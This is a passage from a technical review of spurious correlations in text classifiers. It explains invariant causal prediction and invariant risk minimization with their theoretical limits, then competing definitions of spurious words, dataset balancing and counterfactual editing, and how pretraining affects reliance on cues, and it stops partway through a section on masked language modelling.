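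The cue is more accurate than the core feature in the first training environment (95% against 80%) but less accurate in the second (75% against 80%). Pooling the data hides this difference, because the pooled distribution would be exactly the same if the cue were right 85% of the time in both environments. A method that receives only the pooled data cannot distinguish these two situations, so a better optimizer or more data from the same sources would not help.

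This argument requires a core feature that leaves some labels uncertain, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge in the dialogue that closes their paper. If one predictor makes no errors in any environment, ERM can find it given data from enough environments. They expect ERM to do well when people label existing data, because annotators tend to follow a similar process everywhere. They also suggest that when a model is large relative to its training data, training itself favours low-capacity solutions, which often rely on spurious cues. The invariance explanation can therefore be right about noisy labels without ruling out simplicity bias.

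### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical method for comparing environments, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). ICP relies on the fact that, given all the direct causes of an outcome, its distribution stays the same when other parts of the system change. If some of the causes are missing, or if effects of the outcome are included, the distribution may change.

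ICP has three steps:

1. For every set S of input variables, including the empty set, test whether the label has the same distribution given S in every environment.
2. Keep each set for which the test finds no significant difference.
3. Return only the variables that all the kept sets have in common:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ kept}} S$$

One version of the test fits a regression to all the data using only the variables in S. It then checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The last step takes the intersection because several sets can pass, especially when the environments are similar.

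#### Assumptions and guarantee

The main version of ICP assumes that for some set of variables S*, the same linear equation holds in every environment e:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

Only the variables in S* have nonzero coefficients in γ*. The noise ε must be independent of those variables and have the same distribution in every environment, but the inputs X can have any distribution. In a linear causal system, the direct causes of the label satisfy this assumption if no intervention acts on the label and no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes. Researchers can use ICP without knowing which other variables changed between environments.

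If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha$$

Whenever the test keeps S*, the intersection cannot contain a variable outside S*. The test keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α, so at the usual 5% level, the chance that every returned variable is a direct cause is at least 95%. The guarantee does not ensure that ICP finds every direct cause, and ICP may return nothing. With only one environment, even the empty set satisfies the condition, so ICP makes no causal claims.

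New environments can reveal more causes. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, for example, ICP can identify all the direct causes of the label if, for each variable other than the label, some environment contains a suitable intervention on that variable alone. Researchers can get environments from experiments or by dividing a dataset by a variable that the label does not influence, such as one that was fixed earlier. Dividing it by the label or by a consequence of the label could break the guarantee.

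Peters and colleagues compared methods on 100 kinds of artificial systems, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. ICP kept the rate of false selections at the intended 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more on some systems. Because of this caution, however, ICP was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes on only 23 of the 100 systems. LiNGAM, which assumes non-Gaussian noise, was best on 54.

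#### Applying ICP to the example

With unlimited data, ICP gives these results for the two-environment example:

| Variables in the set | Probability compared | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Label is positive | 50% | 50% | Keep |
| Core feature | Core feature is right | 80% | 80% | Keep |
| Cue | Cue is right | 95% | 75% | Reject |
| Both | Core feature is right when the two disagree | 17% | 57% | Reject |

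ICP correctly rejects both sets that contain the cue. It keeps the empty set and the core feature, but these have no variable in common, so it returns nothing. It keeps the empty set because the labels are equally balanced in both environments.

Suppose instead that the core feature causes the label and points to "positive" in 50% of texts in the first environment and 80% in the second. If the label still matches the feature 80% of the time for either value, 50% of labels are positive in the first environment and 68% in the second. ICP then rejects the empty set and returns the core feature. In an anticausal task, however, a change in class proportions can make the core feature fail the invariance test.

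### From variables to representations

A researcher could apply ICP to text by treating the presence of each token as a variable, but tokens usually don't cause the label. Readers vote a review helpful because of what it explains, and the same words in another order can explain something else. The link between a set of words and the label may therefore shift whenever the topic or style changes, even if readers judge reviews the same way. If every set of words fails the test, ICP identifies no causes. Arjovsky and colleagues make this argument about images, where causal relations hold between the objects in a scene, not between pixels.

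ICP would also have too many sets to test, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 2^30,000 subsets. When Peters and colleagues applied ICP to data on 6,170 yeast genes, they first selected ten possible causes for each gene and then tested sets of at most three. Shortlisting tokens in the same way would make the computation feasible, but it would not make the tokens causes.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, learns a representation instead of selecting variables. A representation Φ is a function that turns a text into numbers, and a classifier w uses those numbers to predict the label. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total loss under one constraint:

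$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in training environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The constraint requires a single classifier w to be optimal for the representation Φ in every training environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means texts with the same representation have the same average label in every environment where they occur.

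ICP's condition is stricter than IRM's when labels are numerical. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a variable X₁ causes Y and the variance of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is the same in both, so X₁ meets IRM's condition. ICP rejects X₁ because the prediction errors are more spread out in the second environment. When there are only two possible labels, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions no longer differ in this way.

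In the two-environment example, a representation that contains the cue violates the constraint because the best classifier for it differs between environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a family of problems that includes this example, only two predictors are invariant, one that uses the core feature alone and one that ignores the input. IRM selects the first because it has the lower loss, 0.72 bits against 1 bit. IRM therefore finds the core feature where ICP returns nothing, but it lacks ICP's guarantee against false selections.

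Giving some environments more weight is a simpler alternative to IRM, but does not always work. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that minimizing the loss in the worst training environment amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the losses. In the two-environment example, the cue is right only 75% of the time in the second environment, so putting all the weight on that environment would make the predicted labels follow the core feature. But if the cue were right 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, it would predict the label more accurately than the core feature under every weighting.

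### The IRMv1 objective

The constraint in IRM is hard to enforce because each candidate representation requires finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, that replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Φ is now the entire model and outputs the final score for each label. The first term, Rᵉ(Φ), is its ordinary loss in environment e. The second term is a penalty, in which w multiplies all the model's scores and stays fixed at 1.0 during training. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1.0. If the gradient is zero, making the model uniformly more or less confident would not improve its predictions there. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with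 λ = 0 the objective reduces to ERM.

In the two-environment example, suppose a model uses only the cue and is always 85% confident, which is the right level for the pooled data. In the first environment the cue is right 95% of the time, so higher confidence would lower the loss, and the gradient of the cross-entropy (in natural logarithms) is −0.17. In the second the cue is right 75% of the time, and the gradient is +0.17. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the model's confidence unchanged. The IRMv1 penalty squares the gradients before adding them, so they cannot cancel. A model that uses only the core feature, with 80% confidence, has a gradient of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

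A more obvious penalty would measure how far the chosen classifier is from the best one for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because its value jumps at the invariant solution, which makes that solution hard to find by gradual adjustment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5 but was flipped in 25% of cases, so a perfect digit classifier could reach only 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments and in 10% of test images. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained with ERM on uncoloured images scored 73.0% at test.

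However, the comparison favoured IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose its training settings using results from the test environment, but chose those for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 model that did best on its training objective had a higher test loss than a model that ignored the input. A user without data from the test environment could therefore have picked a bad model.

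### How many environments IRM needs

The case against pooling does not depend on IRM being a good remedy. A separate question is how many environments it takes to distinguish a core feature from a cue. In the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the input consists of d numbers that are linear mixtures of stable and unstable features, and the label depends linearly on the stable ones. Suppose a linear representation retains r independent directions of the input and is invariant across the training environments. It is then invariant in all environments if there are about

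$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments. For an input of 768 numbers, a common output size for smaller language models, and r = 384, that is about 386 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a sharper result for classification. In their model, each label generates stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable features, whose relation to it varies. The input is a mixture of both, and data from each environment are unlimited. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. When there are no more environments than that, and the unstable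 signals are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss. IRM therefore selects the wrong predictor even with perfect optimization.

This can happen because changes in several cues can cancel out. Suppose cue A has a strength of 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while cue B has strengths of 1 and 3. With equal noise, the sum of the cues has a strength of 4 in both environments, so it looks stable. A third environment in which both cues have a strength of 3 would show that it isn't. If both cues' links with the label reversed at test, the sum would be misleading too. A text classifier can draw on thousands of words, and if their links with the label vary independently, exposing all such combinations would take thousands of environments.

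Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious cues, and no core features, can satisfy the invariance constraint. This predictor makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the combined signal from those cues is strong enough.

For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that uses only the stable features close to the training environments, where almost all the training data lie, and uses all the features everywhere else, as ERM would. In high dimensions, its IRMv1 penalty is tiny, but it matches the ERM predictor on almost every input from a new environment that is far enough from the training environments. If the unstable links are reversed strongly enough there, its error rate can be about 97.5% or higher. Similar results hold for several later alternatives to IRM.

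The nonlinear result proves that such a predictor exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction requires training environments that barely overlap, so that a model can memorize where they lie. This memorization may be harder when the sources of text share most of their vocabulary and style. Still, the result shows that a low penalty on the training environments does not guarantee robustness in a very different one.

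### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

IRMv1 has a further problem that more environments do not necessarily solve. Its penalty checks only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would lower the loss, while the original constraint requires that no change to the classifier would lower it. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor that relies on a spurious cue can pass this weaker check. In their example, the core feature is right 90% of the time, and the cue is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The table gives the squared loss of each method's best predictor. "Linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows without bound.

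| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM relies on the cue more than ERM does, even though the core feature is the better predictor in both training environments. ERM, IRM and linear IRM all assign the same labels here, so their accuracy is equal and the extra loss comes from misplaced confidence.

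The algebra explains why. Take a predictor that treats the two labels symmetrically. Let a be its score for the core feature's label when the cue agrees, and b its score for that label when the cue disagrees. With squared loss, the penalty is zero in every environment only if

$$a=b\quad\text{or}\quad a+b=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}$$

where α is the error rate of the core feature. In the first case, the predictor ignores the cue. The second case, together with the remaining equation for a zero penalty, gives a = 0.96 and b = 0.29 when α = 0.1, which is the linear IRM predictor in the table. It has zero penalty however reliable the cue is. Kamath and colleagues find that linear IRM still chooses it after any number of further environments are added, as long as the cue is right more than 72% of the time in each.

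Solving the equations for other values of α shows that this second case occurs only if the core feature is right at least about 85% of the time. In the two-environment example it is right 80% of the time, so the problem does not arise for squared loss and symmetric predictors. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for the logistic loss with a core feature that was right 95% of the time. When they trained networks on coloured digits with the rates from the table, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the practical failure was milder than the theory predicted.

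Even the original form of IRM can choose badly when several features are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two such features, where the loss from one is always 0.47 and the loss from the other varies with the environment. If the second has a lower loss in every training environment, IRM chooses it, even though its loss is higher elsewhere.

Finite data can also leave no useful predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. A core feature that is right 75% of the time in every environment might be right 75.5% of the time in one sample and 74.5% in another. In a numerical example with small deviations like these, linear IRM produced a predictor that always outputs 0. IRMv1 can tolerate small differences if λ is moderate, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ. If it is too low, the model can keep using the cue, and if it is too high, the model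 may also discard the core feature.

### Later work on these limits

Kamath and colleagues partly answer when invariance in training carries over to new environments. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary analytically (a strict form of smoothness) with some parameter, almost any two training environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in all environments. This result applies to the original form of IRM, while their proof for linear IRM needs infinitely many training environments. If the variation is merely continuous, even infinitely many may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range seen in training.

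Other researchers have changed the objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a companion to IRM called MRI and compares practical versions of both on two tasks with coloured digits. On one task, the test loss was 1.44 for ERM, 0.69 for the best version of IRMv1, 0.64 for the best version of MRI and 0.58 for an oracle. On the other, the losses were 0.73, 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, in the same order. One version of IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks in the paper's comparison. Always predicting 50% gives the same loss, so this version had apparently discarded the core feature along with the cue.

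The theory still has gaps for language models. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues' main guarantee requires both the representation and the classifier to be linear. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) add in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the original guarantees were mainly for predicting numbers, and that later guarantees for classification depend on more specific assumptions. In their experiments, IRMv1 reduced reliance on cues inserted into text, but they trained only a linear output layer on top of a frozen language model. Less is known about how far the guarantees apply to transformers. Fine-tuning the whole model could also give it enough capacity to satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

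## The objection that single words are rarely purely spurious

Both explanations assume that a text contains a cue and a core feature, and that a model could use the core feature and ignore the cue. This assumption fits the word "performances" in a film review, because a reviewer could use another word and hold the same opinion, but it doesn't fit "not". In "The film is not good", the opinion depends on "not", so the word is part of the core feature, although its presence alone is a poor guide to the label. Researchers have proposed several definitions of "spurious" that classify such words differently.

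### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word i,

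$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where xᵢ = 1 means that the text contains the word.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is "amazing". Most film reviews that contain it are favourable, but it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader would not judge a review by this word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, but object to it in systems meant to understand how language expresses sentiment, and in tests of that ability. Whether "amazing" counts as spurious therefore depends partly on what the classifier is for.

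To explain how correlations get into a dataset, they imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever a word appears with the negative label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the positive label is

$$p=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is 50% if r = 0, 67% if r = 0.5 and 91% if r = 0.9. Collecting more data in the same way does not return the share to 50%, and it makes small deviations easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results resemble the biases in real datasets, not that people work like this.

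#### A test for correlated words

The same paper provides a statistical test. Suppose a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of these occurrences has a given label, and chance would give a share p₀. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at a significance level of 1% divided by the number of words to limit false alarms, which means z must exceed roughly 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches that threshold when about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches it at only about 36%. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports an extreme case, the word "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs in the SNLI training data. This gives a z of about 68.

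Many more SNLI words failed the test than earlier analyses had suggested. Those analyses ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which favours words like "nobody". The new test also picked out common words with small deviations, such as "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "near" for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models had learned these correlations. They gave a fine-tuned model a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. With a model trained on SNLI, the probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 7.9 points for neutral and 12.5 points for contradiction. With a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was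 2.2 points. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a full sentence.

They also make an exception to their own rule. In a second task, a model decides whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". They treat each pair of verb and preposition as a feature. When the pair is "have" and "of", the phrase nearly always belongs to the noun, because English hardly ever attaches "of" to "have". They say this correlation is not an artifact, but they rely on knowledge of English grammar to say so, because the statistical test cannot show it.

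### Balancing words and phrases

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a model can still learn spurious cues when each word is equally common under every label. Balancing the data this way is an obvious remedy if every single-word correlation is spurious. In the paper's example, the training set has two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and it would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

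Balancing two-word combinations as well would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove everything the model could learn from, because the combinations determine the label in this dataset. More generally, if no combination of words up to the length of the longest text predicts the label, the dataset contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal.

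They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. A dataset in which gifts appear equally often with happiness and unhappiness would keep a model from learning this default.

Serrano and colleagues tried large-scale balancing on real data. They gave each training example a weight, chosen so that thousands of words would be as evenly spread over the labels as possible. The table shows the average deviation from an even spread for single words, and from the overall label distribution for a sample of 200 two-word phrases:

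| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reducing the bias of single words made the bias of phrases worse, especially in SNLI. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the reweighted data were still significantly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another. The models may have learned the old correlations from the phrases. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that the models see less variety, because reweighting makes unusual examples count for more while their number stays small. In SNLI, most of the original single-word bias also remained.

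### A toy grammar

*Informativeness and Invariance* challenges the claim that all single-word correlations have the same status. It uses a grammar that randomly generates short reviews, each made up of a food, a linking verb and an adjective, such as "The pizza is delicious." The sentiment label depends only on the verb and the adjective. Three numbers control how often each kind of sentence occurs:

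- α links food and sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4.
- β₊ is the share of positive reviews without negation, such as "is delicious". The other positive reviews have the form "isn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of negative reviews without negation, such as "is disappointing". The others have the form "isn't delicious".

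The food, verb and adjective in the sentence can each correlate with sentiment, under different conditions. The food predicts the label if α is not zero. The verb predicts it if β₊ and β₋ differ, because negation is then more common under one label. The adjective predicts it unless β₊ = 1 − β₋, in which case positive adjectives are equally common under both labels.

#### Correlation without influence

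If α = 0.6, positive pizza reviews make up 40% of the data and negative ones 10%, so 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label but doesn't influence it, since changing "The pizza is delicious" to "The sushi is delicious" leaves the label positive.

#### Influence without correlation

Now let β₊ = β₋ = 0.5, so that these four forms are equally common:

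| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious. | Positive |
| The pizza isn't disappointing. | Positive |
| The pizza is disappointing. | Negative |
| The pizza isn't delicious. | Negative |

This is the XOR pattern that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied. Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses it, so a search for words correlated with the label would miss both.

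#### Ordinary language between these cases

Real reviewers do not balance their negations so exactly. If β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8, about 82% of reviews with a positive adjective are positive, and 67% of reviews with a negated verb are negative. These correlations can appear even if no reviewer or annotator is biased. All three parts are uninformative only if α = 0 and both β values are exactly one half, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Natural text will therefore almost never meet Gardner and colleagues' standard.

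*Informativeness and Invariance* concludes that a correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be spurious in the causal sense. The correlations most worth removing, those of words like "pizza" that do not affect the label, are also the least likely to last. A group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one using "amazing" as a criticism.

The grammar also shows how the invariance explanation can accommodate words like "not". Suppose reviewers use negation more often in one environment than in another. The verb alone and the adjective alone will then usually relate differently to the label in each environment, so the test used in ICP would reject each word on its own. The test would accept the pair, because "isn't delicious" is negative in both environments. The invariant core feature is the combination, so a method that searched only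 for invariant single words would miss it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction with two quantities from the study of causation. Take a feature Xᵢ, such as the word in one position, and let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label a text would have if that feature were xᵢ and everything else stayed the same. Averaged over the rest of the text, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

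$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \mid X_i=x_i,\;Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \mid X_i\neq x_i,\;Y\neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label of a text that has both the feature and the label y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text that has neither would change its label to y.

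"Titanic" may predict a favourable review because famous films tend to get good reviews. But replacing "Titanic" with another film's title in "Titanic is great" leaves the review positive, and adding "Titanic" to a negative review does not improve the writer's opinion. Each change therefore has about zero probability of changing the review's sentiment.

The word "not" has a high probability of necessity (PN) for the negative label. Replacing "not" with "very" in "The film is not good" makes the review positive. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, because adding "not" to a positive review does not reliably make it negative. For example, "The plot is simple, but I loved it" stays positive when "simple" is changed to "not simple".

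A model should therefore ignore "Titanic" and use "not" together with its context. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) calls these two goals invariance and sensitivity. It illustrates sensitivity with the premise "I love dogs". The hypothesis "I don't love dogs" contradicts this premise, "I don't love cats" is neutral, and the example counts "I don't fear dogs" as entailed. A model that ignored "don't" could not tell these hypotheses from their opposites, and a model that relied on "don't" alone would call all three contradictions.

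Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so both words are spurious, but only "Titanic" is irrelevant. They admit that this definition may be too strict. Context can change the effect of almost any word, so nearly every word is spurious to some degree.

#### Removing a feature from a model

If this distinction is right, deleting information about a feature from a model should be harmless when the feature is irrelevant and harmful when it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI, using "!!", which they added to the ends of hypotheses, as the irrelevant feature and word overlap between premise and hypothesis as the necessary one.

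They fine-tuned RoBERTa on data in which the feature did not predict the label. They then trained a linear probe to detect the feature, removed the direction the probe used from the representation, and repeated this with a new probe. After about 300 rounds, the overlap feature was largely gone, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy, which makes it less likely that the procedure damaged the representation in general. The result for negation was less clear, as accuracy stayed much higher than in the overlap test before dropping suddenly.

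In a second experiment, the researchers trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailed pairs, although overlap had never predicted the label in training. The same test with "!!" showed no large difference. Pairs with high and low overlap seem to require different knowledge, which balancing the labels does not supply. For example, "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, but a model needs to know about geography to connect living in northern Canada with living somewhere cold.

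A model that combines overlap with other information has to represent overlap, so being able to extract the feature from its representation does not prove that the model misuses it. After training on balanced data, the extractability score for overlap barely changed (from 3.5 to 3.6), while the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2. One of three other training methods also greatly reduced the score for "!!", and the other two left it close to its original value.

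Challenge sets are also harder to interpret. To test whether a model relies on word overlap alone, researchers must keep the overlap and change the context, which can introduce unfamiliar sentence structures. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS but on 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MultiNLI. Some of its failures on HANS may come from the unfamiliar structures.

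### Comparing the definitions

A purely statistical definition cannot distinguish an irrelevant word from a meaningful one. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call a token spurious if the label's entropy, or uncertainty, is much lower given that token than given other tokens, although they note that some such links may be meaningful. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If 95% of the reviews containing "excellent" are positive, the label's entropy given that word is about 0.29 bits. Given a typical word, it is close to 1 bit, so the definition would count "excellent" as spurious.

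*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) uses word frequency to help separate spurious words from meaningful ones. It treats a word as spurious if it is both strongly associated with a label and rare, so the director's name "Nolan" qualifies and "good" does not. But frequency is only a rough substitute for meaning, so this test could also flag a rare word of praise such as "sublime" and miss a common spurious word.

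The table applies five definitions to film reviews in which "Titanic" and "excellent" go with praise and "not" goes with criticism:

| A word is spurious if | "Titanic" | "not" | "excellent" | Needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts the label at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Word counts |
| It alone nearly fixes the label | Only if the link is very strong | Only if the link is very strong | Probably | Word counts |
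| Its link with the label changes between environments | Probably | Often | Less often | Several environments |
| It predicts the label without influencing it | Yes | No | No | Causal knowledge or edited texts |
| It is not sufficient for the label | Yes | Yes | To some degree | Causal knowledge or edited texts |

Only the fourth definition separates "Titanic" from the other two words, and label counts are not enough to apply it. The fifth also does so once PN is added. *Informativeness and Invariance* argues that no meaningful definition is possible without domain knowledge, such as knowing that an actor's identity does not determine whether a review is favourable.

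### What deciding costs

When domain knowledge does not settle the question, researchers can change the word and ask people to label the new text. Joshi and colleagues did this for 20 examples per feature, using a language model to fill in replacements. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples are enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0, but too few to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7. Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI with 20 examples each would take 560,000 judgements, more than the number of sentence pairs in its training set.

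Some methods need fewer judgements. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), people label 200 to 300 words as genuine or spurious, and a classifier then sorts the remaining words. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) replaces words like "boring" with their antonyms and automatically reverses the label. This avoids new labelling, but a person or program must first separate words that determine the label, such as "boring", from words that do not, such as "free", which is common in negative book reviews.

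Edited texts can also introduce new correlations. In one reported case, people edited SNLI examples to change their labels, and the share of contradictions among examples with negation rose from 52% to 66%. Gardner and colleagues recommend that edits change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions came close to this and removed almost all the detectable word correlations. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before. If an edit always reverses the label, any word the editor leaves alone becomes associated with the other label.

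Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimate a word's influence from existing labels. They then train the classifier to give the word that much influence instead of none. They argue that a rating such as "8/10" can mislead a model when the rest of a review is negative, but helps when the text is ambiguous. The table gives their results for film reviews that contain ratings:

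| Training method | Accuracy on negative reviews with a high rating | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 89.0% |
| Rating deleted from the text | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Target set to the estimated influence | 15.3% | 89.4% |
| Target set to zero influence | 33.3% | 89.3% |

Deleting the rating lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points, which supports the argument that the rating contains useful information. But on the difficult reviews, a target of zero worked better than the estimated influence, with almost the same overall accuracy. On two datasets of online comments, the estimated influence worked slightly better. The estimates can also be wrong. In artificial data where a word's true influence was 50 percentage points and some kinds of text almost never contained it, the average error was 1.4 points with BERT and 15.6 with the smaller DistilBERT.

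Even an accurate estimate would not settle every case, because it measures how annotators respond to a word, and someone still has to judge whether that response is right. In the CivilComments dataset, 58% of comments with "guys" were toxic, but the word's estimated influence on the label was close to zero, as one would expect. For "gay", the estimate was about 22 percentage points, higher than the 15 points for "racist". Bansal and Sharma interpret this as possible annotator bias, since the word "gay" should not make a comment toxic.

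## What pretraining changes

If extractability helps determine which features a model uses, pretraining should change a network's behaviour. Tu and colleagues tested this by training BERT-base on the same labelled data from random weights and from pretrained ones. A model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50% on HANS. BERT-base scored 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5% with it.

They ran the same comparison on Quora Question Pairs, with PAWS as the challenge set, and added larger models. BERT-large has 340 million parameters. The RoBERTa models share BERT's architecture but learned from about ten times as much text. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs:

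| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, larger models and more pretraining text were both associated with higher accuracy. On PAWS, pretraining barely helped, and BERT-base did worse with it than without it. All the PAWS scores are poor, since a model that labeled every pair a non-paraphrase would score about 69%.

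There are two main accounts of how pretraining helps. In one, it lets the model use the surrounding words in place of the cue. In the other, it helps the model learn from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Both accounts date from 2020 to 2023 and are based on masked language models that are now several generations old, so the scores are outdated, but the proposed mechanisms could still matter for newer models.

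### A substitute for the cue

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) first proposed the idea of a substitute, and *On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang, 2023) gave revised proofs and experiments. The argument starts from simplicity bias. Chiang assumes that the cue word X₁ predicts the label Y well but not perfectly, and that the rest of the text, X₂, determines Y completely. A network may still rely on X₁, because one word is easier to learn from than a whole context.

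During masked-word pretraining, the model estimates how likely each word is to fill a gap, given the rest of the text:

$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$$

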